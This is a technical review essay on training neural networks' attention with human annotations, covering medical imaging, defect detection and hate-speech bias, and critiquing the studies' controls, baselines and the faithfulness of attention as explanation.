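*Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection* (Zhang, Hann and colleagues, 2020) targets false positives caused by movement outside the heart. Its network checks heart scans that combine seven MRI images taken during one breath-hold. If the patient moves between images, parts of the combined scan are unusable. The network decides whether movement has spoiled each of six segments of the heart wall. Without attention supervision, its Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted the stomach or lungs, whose movement does not affect the result.

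The researchers trained each segment's attention map to match that segment's outline. The outline shows where the segment is whether or not movement has spoiled the image, so the loss also applies to clean scans, where false positives arise.

Supervision raised AUC from 0.885 to 0.897 for segments and from 0.874 to 0.891 for whole scans. Agreement with the human reader rose from 90.7% to 91.7% of segments. Both agreement figures are only slightly above the 90.0% that a program would have reached by calling every segment clean, because the reader had found movement in only 1,536 of 15,408 segments.

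A subset of 163 scans with other artefacts, such as poor timing or magnetic field distortions, is a better test of the idea. On these scans, agreement rose from 83.2% to 90.6%. One would expect this larger gain if supervision made the network less sensitive to irrelevant features. But Zhang and colleagues report neither specificity nor precision, so the gain could come from fewer false alarms, fewer missed artefacts, or both.

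They also found many of the network's apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. A second reader rescored the scans on which the network and the first reader had disagreed about at least one segment. This reader knew the scans were disputed but did not see the earlier scores. The new scores matched the network's 83.0% of the time and the first reader's 61.2% of the time. A false-positive rate calculated from the original labels would therefore include some correct detections.

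### Retinal lesions and their look-alikes

Unlike the jaw and heart studies, *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) supervised actual attention weights. The model detects four signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates. Each type of lesion has its own learned query, which places attention weights on 1,024 positions in the image. A small network then uses the weighted sum to predict whether the lesion is present.

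The alignment loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with a supervision weight of 0.3, applied only when the lesion is present. The researchers tested four types of lesion on two datasets, DDR and TJDR, and trained four models with the loss and four without it. Average AUC rose in six of the eight comparisons and was unchanged in the other two, but only the improvement for haemorrhages on TJDR, from 0.861 to 0.925, was statistically significant in every pair of runs.

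Alghamdi and colleagues report AUC, average precision and F1, but not specificity or precision at a threshold. F1 alone does not determine the false-positive rate. For microaneurysms on DDR, F1 was 0.714, but flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.711 with a false-positive rate of 100%, because 124 of the 225 test images contain microaneurysms.

How well the model avoids false positives also depends heavily on which negative images it is tested on. The table shows the supervised model's AUC for microaneurysms against different groups of images without them.

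| Images without microaneurysms | Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy retinas | e-ophtha | 0.962 |
| Healthy retinas | TJDR | 0.942 |
| Exudates only | TJDR | 0.949 |
| Haemorrhages | TJDR | 0.866 |
| Haemorrhages | DDR | 0.580 |

In DDR, small haemorrhages have almost the same size and contrast as microaneurysms. The model's average predicted probability of microaneurysms was 0.807 for images with haemorrhages but no microaneurysms, compared with 0.857 for images with microaneurysms. Ophthalmologists can't reliably distinguish the two lesions on such photographs either, so better-placed attention could probably remove few of these false positives.

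Supervision even increased attention to look-alikes. On DDR images without microaneurysms, the microaneurysm query placed 5.2% of its attention on other lesions with supervision and 2.2% without it. The same shift occurred for every lesion in both datasets. This makes sense because attention weights must sum to one even when the lesion is absent, and the alignment loss does not apply to those images, so a query trained to find a lesion tends to attend to whatever resembles it.

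Yet detection on these images did not get noticeably worse. AUC rose in six of the eight comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.001 in the other. The layers after the attention can apparently still reject a look-alike that receives extra weight, so the model does not necessarily raise a false alarm when its map highlights the wrong lesion.

### Defective bottles

In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-placed maps improve classification of glass bottles as good or defective. Their dataset has 229 photographs of good bottles and 63 of defective ones, with every defect outlined. They supervised the average of a convolutional network's last feature maps, which is neither a set of attention weights nor a gradient-based map. They tried four networks with five random seeds each, with and without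 60 extra artificial images of defective bottles.

The researchers measured how well the maps located defects by calculating the chance that a random defective pixel had a higher value than a random clean one. This score improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons, although they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Classification did not change significantly in any of the eight. For ResNet50 trained only on real photographs, the localisation score rose from 0.464 to 0.550, while the AUC for classifying bottles fell from 0.834 to 0.774. The fall was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that better localisation led to better decisions.

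Their method's loss for good bottles penalises a high average value on the map. This should help prevent false positives, but the researchers first rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The loss is therefore the same whether the network responds strongly or weakly to a harmless reflection. The network can reduce the penalty by concentrating its response in a smaller area, without making it weaker.

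The study reports F1, AUC and recall, which can be used to estimate the number of false alarms. For EfficientNetB0 trained on real photographs, the averages imply about 1.3 false alarms among 20 good test bottles without supervision and 1.5 with it. Each false alarm adds five percentage points to the false-positive rate, so a test this small could detect only a very large effect.

### Harmless posts that name a group

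For hate speech, the most relevant published measure is BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative"), the bias score that *Bi-Attention HateXplain* reports. It is the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic post that doesn't mention a particular group a higher score than a random harmless post that does. It falls when the classifier gives harmless posts high scores for naming the group.

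Suppose two harmless posts that mention Muslims get scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and two toxic posts that do not mention them get 0.9 and 0.6. The toxic post scores higher in three of the four pairs of one toxic and one harmless post, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags one of the harmless posts. At 0.8 it flags neither, but the BPSN AUC is still 0.75. The BPSN AUC can also improve because the toxic posts get higher scores, even if the harmless posts' scores stay the same.

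Researchers calculate this score for each group and combine the results with a power mean:

$$\text{BPSN}_{\text{combined}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} \text{BPSN}_g^{-5}\right)^{-1/5} .$$

The exponent gives the groups with the lowest scores the most influence on the combined score. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for three groups have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a combined score of 0.61.

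Eilertsen and colleagues list the combined scores for several models on HateXplain.

| Model | Without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model of Mathew and colleagues | 0.662 | 0.691 |
| BERT model of Mathew and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.717 | 0.718 |

The first row's score of 0.691 for the supervised recurrent model is probably a copying error, because the table by Eilertsen and colleagues also lists 0.691 as this model's score on the neighbouring bias measure. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* gives the model a score of 0.636, which would mean that supervision made it worse.

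The BERT result of Mathew and colleagues is the best evidence for a benefit. The increase of 0.036 is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.003 that Eilertsen and colleagues found across seeds for their own model, although the table gives no standard deviation for the earlier models. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to spread its attention evenly over harmless posts, which could explain the improvement, but they trained their recurrent model the same way and its score apparently fell.

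Supervised Rational Attention's scores are not directly comparable with those of these older models, because Eilertsen and colleagues created their own split of the data and appear to have copied the older scores rather than retrained the models on it. Their own unsupervised BERT is the relevant baseline. Supervision raised its BPSN AUC from 0.717 to 0.718 in the main results and to 0.721 in a separate set of runs. Raising the supervision weight tenfold, to 100, gave 0.719.

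The same problem affects their claim about missed hate speech. BNSP AUC makes the reverse comparison, between toxic posts that mention a group and harmless posts that do not, so it falls when the model misses attacks on that group. Eilertsen and colleagues compare their score of 0.835 with 0.763 for the supervised BERT of Mathew and colleagues. But their own model scored 0.817 without supervision, so most of the difference must come from the data split or other details of training.

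In these experiments, attention that matched the human marks more closely did not bring fewer signs of bias. Supervised Rational Attention greatly improved the match but left BPSN AUC almost unchanged. The supervised BERT of Mathew and colleagues had a higher BPSN AUC than ordinary BERT, although its attention matched the human marks slightly less well. If the supervision caused that gain, it did so without bringing the attention closer to the human marks.

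Eilertsen and colleagues also evaluated their model without the 335 test posts whose labels their reviewers had judged problematic, and accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. Those posts all came from the model's apparent errors, so removing them was bound to improve its score. In a fair check, reviewers would examine a random sample of posts without seeing the model's predictions.

These HateXplain results don't include the share of harmless posts that each model flags. Anyone with the models' predictions could calculate it in minutes, separately for posts that mention a group and posts that don't.

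### Reducing false positives without annotations

Annotation is expensive, so supervised attention also has to compete with methods that need no marks. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted to stop BERT from relying too heavily on particular words, such as the names of groups. Earlier methods often needed a list of those words. Theirs instead encourages every token to spread its attention widely. For token $i$, the spread is the entropy

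$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $j$. Training rewards high entropy in every layer. In a 20-word post, a token that attends equally to all words has an entropy of 3.00. If it puts 81% of its attention on one word and 1% on each of the others, its entropy is 1.05.

This pushes attention in nearly the opposite direction from rationale supervision, which concentrates it on a few marked words. It resembles the uniform attention target that Mathew and colleagues used for harmless posts, but it applies to hateful posts too. Attanasio and colleagues report that the method matched or exceeded the best existing results for hate-speech classification and bias on three English and Italian datasets. If spreading attention reduces bias as much as concentrating it on rationales does, the benefit may not depend on knowing which words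 justify the label. Settling this would require comparing both methods on the same HateXplain split at the same sensitivity.

Attention learned without guidance is also sometimes credited with reducing false alarms. *Single-modal and Multi-modal False Arrhythmia Alarm Reduction* (Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah, 2019) presents a filter for heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, where earlier studies had found that almost 90% of alarms can be false. The network uses attention to weight parts of each signal before an LSTM processes them. With three signals (the heart's electrical activity, blood pressure and a light-based pulse measurement), it had 93.88% sensitivity, 92.05% specificity and 79.31% precision.

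The stated sample is 220 recordings, but these percentages correspond exactly to 200. The filter kept 46 of 49 true alarms and let through 12 of 151 false ones. About a quarter of the alarms in this sample were true. If only 10% were true, as in the worst intensive-care units, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 57%. The filter would still silence about 6% of the true alarms, which might be unacceptable when the alarm signals a life-threatening rhythm.

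Mousavi and colleagues did not test their network without attention, so how much attention contributed is unknown. The additional signals did matter. With electrical activity alone, the network had a sensitivity of 73.33% and a specificity of 87.74%.

*Adding an Attention Layer Improves the Performance of a Neural Network Architecture for Synonymy Prediction in the UMLS Metathesaurus* (Nguyen and Bodenreider, 2022) compares an LSTM network with and without attention. The network decides whether two terms from different medical vocabularies mean the same thing. Adding an attention layer, without human annotations to supervise it, raised precision from 88.75% to 92.38% and lowered recall from 92.54% to 91.12%. For every 1,000 true matches in the data, the network with attention would propose about 75 false matches instead of 117, and miss 89 true ones instead of 75. A stricter threshold on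 the original network would also have produced fewer false matches and missed more true ones, so part of the reduction may not be due to attention.

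## Testing whether the annotations caused the improvement

A model trained with human annotations differs from an ordinary one in other ways besides where it attends. Its training objective has an extra term, its developers have usually tuned more settings, and results vary by chance from one training run to the next. Any of these could reduce false positives. To show that the annotations caused the improvement, researchers have to change the annotations and keep everything else the same.

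### Controls

The simplest baseline is the same model trained without the attention loss (λ = 0). Comparing against it shows whether attention supervision helped, but not whether the human annotations did. To test the annotations, researchers apply the same loss, with the same λ, to randomly chosen words. A uniform target tests whether keeping attention from concentrating on a few words is enough to produce the improvement.

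Each version needs to be trained with several random seeds. Eilertsen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.010 in macro F1 across seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.008, so a gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. With 25 runs of each model, the standard error falls to 0.003. Fixing a single seed, as in *Disagreeing Rationales*, makes results repeatable but doesn't show how much they depend on the seed.

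The baseline also needs as much tuning as the supervised model. If 20 equally good settings have validation scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.9 points above average. Fresh test data removes most of that advantage, but a baseline with a poorly chosen learning rate will still do badly on any data.

### Earlier tests with the wrong targets

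*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) showed why random targets matter. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about pictures, and it can often guess the answer from the question alone. The study used a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions, so such guesses fail. Two existing methods trained gradient-based maps, rather than attention weights, to match the image regions people considered important.

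With one of the methods, human marks raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy was nearly the same when the marks were inverted, so that the model learned to favour irrelevant regions (48.0%), and when the importance scores were random (48.1%). Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human marks. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss had helped by weakening what the model had learned about common answers. They then trained a model with the usual loss and a second loss that pushed the scores of all possible answers to zero on 1% of the training questions. This model needed no marks and reached 48.9%.

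Human marks can improve accuracy when random marks do not. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained a model to match a gradient-based map to the marks, to answer from the important regions alone, and to be uncertain when it saw only unimportant ones. On questions about computer-generated scenes, with a similar shift in common answers, accuracy was 36.8% without supervision, 43.8% with human marks and 33.3% with random ones. Because random marks lowered accuracy, the 10.5-point gap between human and random marks overstates the benefit of human marks, which was 7.0 points over the unsupervised model. A version trained to answer with random regions hidden, which needs no marks, reached 39.1%, 4.7 points below the model trained with human marks.

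In text classification, Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with shuffled attention targets. Its accuracy was 89.50%, below both the model trained without attention supervision (89.77%) and the one trained on the real targets (90.17%). The main results use 25 seeds, so this is good evidence that which words the targets emphasized mattered for that task.

### Human marks against random words

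Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison for transformers. They call the random-word baseline unexplored, overlooking the shuffled targets that Stacey's group used, but they tested it on more tasks than Stacey's group did. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on two sets of film reviews, on HateXplain, and on VAST, a set of newspaper comments labelled for or against a topic. They trained on 100, 200 and 500 texts as well as on the full sets, with five alignment losses and three seeds.

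For each text, they chose at random as many words as were marked, using unmarked words wherever possible. For SST, the set of short film-review excerpts, an algorithm derived the marks from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. These marks cover 10 of 22 tokens on average, so the "random" target covers 10 of the other 12 and is close to the reverse of the human target.

The table shows BERT's macro F1 on full-length film reviews. The last two columns are averages over the five losses. The "spread attention" column uses the entropy method of Attanasio and colleagues as the uniform control.

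| Training reviews | No supervision | Spread attention | Random words | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With 200 and 500 reviews, random words produced most of the improvement. Human marks scored slightly higher in every row, but the test set has only 189 reviews, so a lead of 0.02 is about four reviews.

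The similarity comes partly from the targets themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not sharpen their softmax, so the human and random targets share about 90% of their weight in an average film review. A sharper target would have given the human annotations a better chance of affecting the results.

SST is a stronger test, because its texts are short and the two targets agree on only 56% of the weight. Random words still did about as well as human marks. After training on 200 excerpts with the squared-error loss, BERT had an average F1 on four other sets of reviews of 0.77 with human marks and 0.75 with random words. Without attention supervision, it scored 0.36.

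That baseline is suspiciously low, since a classifier that gives every review the same label would score about 0.33 on a balanced set. The unsupervised model had learned almost nothing. Its learning rate was $10^{-4}$, the highest in the range that the researchers searched, while the supervised models used $6\times10^{-5}$. With 500 excerpts and a lower learning rate, the unsupervised model scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for human marks and 0.76 for random words. Much of the apparent gain at 200 excerpts may therefore come from a baseline that failed to train.

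The baseline for 500 full-length reviews also looks weak, with an F1 of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three seeds. In another experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a misleading cue in a quarter of 500 reviews, and the unsupervised model scored 0.89 on unaltered test reviews. A misleading cue shouldn't make a model better at classifying reviews that lack the cue, so the 0.74 is probably due to bad luck or bad settings.

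The uniform control is harder to interpret. As printed, its loss has the wrong sign, so minimising it would concentrate attention instead of spreading it. This may be a misprint. But the random-word target for a long review is already about 90% uniform, so it is odd that this target helped while an explicit attempt to spread attention had no effect.

On hate speech, DeBERTa trained on all 14,102 posts scored 0.68 without supervision, 0.72 to 0.73 with human marks, 0.71 to 0.74 with random words, and 0.74 with the entropy method. With only 500 posts, human marks had a clear advantage under the Kullback–Leibler loss: they scored 0.71, compared with 0.45 for random words and 0.39 for no supervision. That advantage disappeared on three hate-speech datasets from other sources, where the averages were 0.35 with human marks, 0.37 with random words and 0.45 without supervision.

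The stance results on VAST mean little because the test set has only 21 comments, so a single comment changes accuracy by almost five points. A separate set of tweets about presidential candidates is more informative. On these tweets, DeBERTa trained on all 519 comments scored 0.36 without attention supervision, 0.47 when the attention mass loss used human-marked words, and 0.46 when it used random words.

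### Whether the extra loss prevents overfitting

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention supervision adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to overfit (memorise details that don't carry over to new texts). To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts. Shuffled labels have no connection to the texts, so a model can fit them only by memorising.

Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit the shuffled labels after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The supervised models did not fit them during the about 150 steps shown. Their loss curves looked much the same whether the attention was supervised with human annotations or with random words.

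This shows that the extra loss slows memorisation, whichever words it steers attention towards. It doesn't show that noise is the reason, or that slower memorisation produced the gains on correctly labelled texts. A lower learning rate would also slow memorisation. If these runs used the settings listed for 500 film reviews, the unsupervised DeBERTa had twice the learning rate of the supervised one, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would compare attention supervision with ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as a lower learning rate or earlier stopping.

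The overfitting account fits the pattern across studies. Random words helped most when Herrewijnen and colleagues trained on a few hundred texts, and shuffled targets slightly hurt performance when Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000. A model with that much data needs little protection against memorising, so an uninformative extra loss can only interfere with learning.

### What SHAP detected

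If human marks change which words a model relies on, a method that doesn't use the attention weights should detect the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It divides a prediction among the words by measuring how much the output changes when each word is added to various subsets of the others. For word $i$ in a text with word set $N$ of size $n$, the Shapley value is

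$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when it sees only the words in $S$.

Suppose that for the two-word text "dull plot", the probability of a negative label is 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.90 with only "dull" visible, 0.50 with only "plot" visible and 0.95 with both visible. Adding "dull" raises the probability by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.45 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The same calculation gives 0.025 for "plot", and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.45. A long text has far too many subsets of words to try them all, so Herrewijnen and colleagues used an approximation that hides groups of words.

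They calculated SHAP values for 100 test texts from each dataset, except VAST, where they used 21. They measured the chance that a word the annotators had marked had a higher SHAP value than an unmarked one, and did the same for attention weights. SHAP values matched the marks better when the model classified more accurately, but not when its attention matched the marks better. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports similar results with other attribution methods.

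One explanation is that supervision changes the attention weights without changing what the model relies on. But the SHAP score also barely moved when the model's behaviour clearly changed. In the experiment with a planted cue, human marks raised BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83 and the attention score from 0.49 to 0.69, while the SHAP score rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

The way the researchers scored SHAP may explain this, because the score compares marked words with all unmarked ones, and the planted punctuation was a small share of the unmarked ones. If a review has 456 unmarked tokens and 25 of them are planted punctuation, moving all 25 from the top of the ranking to the bottom raises the score by only 25/456, or about 0.05. The total SHAP value of the punctuation would have been a more sensitive measure.

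### Planted punctuation in film reviews

Human marks most clearly did better than random words in the planted-cue experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the negative ones. A model could then classify the altered reviews from their punctuation alone.

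They tested each model on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered ("clean") reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. The random targets never included either mark. The table gives BERT's F1 with the squared-error loss. Every version scored 1.00 on reviews with the same cue.

| Training reviews with the cue | Clean: none | Clean: random | Clean: human | Reversed: none | Reversed: random | Reversed: human |
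|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, F1 on clean reviews was 0.55 without supervision, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human annotations. Slower memorisation alone can't explain this gap, since random words should have had the same effect.

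At 75%, human marks scored higher than random words on clean reviews with four of the five losses. With order loss, human marks scored 0.76 and random words 0.77. The published standard deviations don't help us judge these gaps, because those for clean reviews repeat the ones for reviews with the cue.

In the 75% setting, only 125 of the 500 training reviews lacked the cue. Without attention supervision, BERT did about as well on clean reviews as it had after training on 100 or 200 ordinary reviews, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about sentiment from the 375 altered reviews. With human annotations, BERT apparently learned from the wording of those reviews too.

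The model kept using the punctuation. When the cue was reversed, its F1 was 0.01, so it misclassified almost every review. If "positive" is the class of interest, nearly every negative review with exclamation marks was a false positive.

The target did little to steer BERT away from the cue. Suppose an average review has 25 sentence-ending marks, none of them highlighted. Attention spread evenly over 489 tokens would put 5.1% of its weight on those marks, and the human target would put 4.6% there. A model could therefore match the target perfectly and still detect the cue. However, raising λ improved F1 on reversed reviews when half the training reviews had the cue, so stronger supervision may help.

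DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation. When 75% of training reviews contained the cue and the loss was absolute error, its F1 on reversed reviews was 0.05 without supervision, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human marks. On clean reviews, the scores were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.94. An F1 of 0.37 is still worse than guessing, and its listed standard deviation is 0.24. With three of the other four losses, human marks did no better than random words on the reversed reviews. With the order loss, human marks did better (0.45 against 0.31), but both models had become much worse at classifying clean reviews.

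In a hate-speech filter, the equivalent of the planted punctuation is a group name that appears mostly in hateful training posts. Better results on clean reviews suggest that human marks can help the filter recognise hate that doesn't mention the group. But supervision is supposed to prevent false positives on harmless posts that do mention it. Those posts are more like the reversed reviews, where the marks barely helped BERT at 75%.

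The comparison is inexact because the planted cue ended every sentence, whereas a harmless post may name a group only once. A real cue may therefore be easier to overcome. But a developer who already knows the cue can act on it directly, for example by adding harmless training posts that mention the group or by replacing the group's name with those of other groups. Attention supervision should have to reduce false positives more than these simpler changes do.

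### Gains across models and tasks

A gain on one task is weak evidence of a gain on another. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports results for the same kind of supervision on four models of similar size, in 14 task settings from six datasets. The tasks include hate speech, sentiment, inference, detecting arguments, and detecting names or grammatical phrases. BERT and ModernBERT attend to the whole text, while Pythia and GPT-Neo attend only to the current and earlier tokens. The researchers used three seeds and resampled the runs to judge whether an average gain was consistent.

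| Model | Settings with an average gain | Settings with a consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Average F1 rose in 27 of 56 comparisons. In 10 of those the gain was consistent, meaning that all three supervised runs beat all three baseline runs. With only three runs of each, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if supervision had no effect, or in about three of the 56 comparisons. Ten is more than that, so some of the gains are probably real. In six comparisons, supervision made the model consistently worse.

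The largest gain again started from a weak baseline. Supervision with the union of the annotators' marks raised ModernBERT's F1 on HateXplain by 22%, from 0.50 to about 0.61, but BERT scored 0.66 on the same task without attention supervision. BERT's own largest gain is more persuasive. Its F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79 when detecting arguments on topics absent from its training data.

The researchers kept most settings at their defaults and gave the alignment loss a fixed weight, so better tuning might have changed the results in either direction. They also did not run a control that aligned attention with random words, so even the ten consistent gains could come from the extra loss rather than the annotations.

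The time spent highlighting passages could also go to labelling more documents. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, trained models on 87,252 pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. In early trials, using highlighted passages as attention masks worked less well than adding them to the training set as short extra texts. Adding 96,679 passages this way raised accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, while adding the same number of complete labelled reports instead raised it to 0.903.

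This comparison favours the extra reports because it matches the number of passages and reports, not the time spent annotating them. The average passage has 14 words and the average training report has 594, and someone who has just read a report to label it can highlight a passage quickly. A fair test would allow the same number of hours for highlighting passages as for labelling extra reports.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

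- Check for a random-word control with the same loss and λ. The human marks should do better than both the random words and no supervision, since random words can do harm.
- Look at the baseline's actual score. If it is close to what a model gets by always giving the same label, the baseline probably failed to train.
- Compare the gain with the variation across seeds, and convert it into a number of test cases.
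- Find out how many settings the researchers tried for each model, and whether they chose the baseline's learning rate as carefully as λ.
- Work out how much the human target differs from a random or uniform one. If they are nearly the same, a tie between them shows little about the marks.
- For a known cue, look for the false-positive rate on negative cases that contain it, measured at the same sensitivity for every model.

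## Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

Researchers who supervise attention hope that the weights will show readers why the model flagged a case. This assumes that attention weights can explain a decision. Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether they can, and later researchers have mostly built on those papers' tests. Both papers studied ordinary attention, trained on labels alone.

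### Two requirements for a faithful explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace's opening example is a negative film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace then found another set of weights that emphasised "was", and the output was still 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word would mislead a reader.

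Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer. They tested the models on seven two-class tasks, with texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested them on question answering and SNLI, the natural language inference dataset. For comparison, they trained a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information from its neighbours.

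### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two measures rank 70% of the pairs in the same order. The table gives averages, with a range where Jain and Wallace report each class separately.

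| Dataset | Gradient: LSTM | Leave-one-out: LSTM | Gradient: separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
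| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Agreement was weak for the LSTM and much stronger for the encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

Kendall's τ is a poor measure for this purpose because it counts every pair of words equally, so it depends mostly on the order of words with little weight. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and so 15,931 pairs, of which only 178 include the most heavily weighted word. Moving that word from the top of one ranking to the bottom would change τ by only about 0.02.

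Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains their results. The same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, except on SNLI.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson correlation instead, which gives more influence to the few words with large weights. In their LSTMs, attention and gradients had an average correlation of 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace had found a τ of 0.08 to 0.13 on 20 Newsgroups. The models differ, so the choice of statistic may not account for the whole gap, but τ evidently understates how well attention and gradients agree about the most important words.

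Agreement with gradients or leave-one-out scores is also a questionable test, because nobody knows that those scores are right. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the test treats one method as nearly ideal. She adds that *Order in the Court* (2021) found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Low agreement with one of them is therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

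### Shuffling the weights and searching for alternatives

To test whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in output. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

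They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost the same. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the original weights and $\hat y(\alpha)$ the output with weights $\alpha$. The search looks for $k$ alternatives at once:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\ldots,\alpha^{(k)}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big]+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

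$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big]\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 when they are identical and at most about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in output. With two classes, it is the change in the predicted probability. The second sum rewards alternatives that also differ from one another. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

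For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the originals was close to 0.69. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found few very different weights that gave the same prediction. When it predicted no diabetes, the weights could change a lot with little effect on the output.

Some of the alternative attention weights are less surprising than their distance from the original weights suggests. In one question-answering example, John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The search moved the attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's without changing the answer, but both positions hold the same word.

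### Why the prediction can stay the same

The arithmetic of a two-class model makes such alternatives easy to find. The final layer multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by a learned vector $\theta$, and a sigmoid turns the result into a probability:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta^\top \sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\Big),\qquad s_i = \theta^\top h_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is the evidence that hidden state $i$ provides for the positive class. The prediction depends only on the attention-weighted average of these values. Suppose three states have values 2, 1 and 3. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an average of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 also give 1.9, although most of the attention has moved. In a 179-word review, 178 weights can vary independently because all 179 must sum to one, and the prediction fixes only their weighted average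 of the $s_i$.

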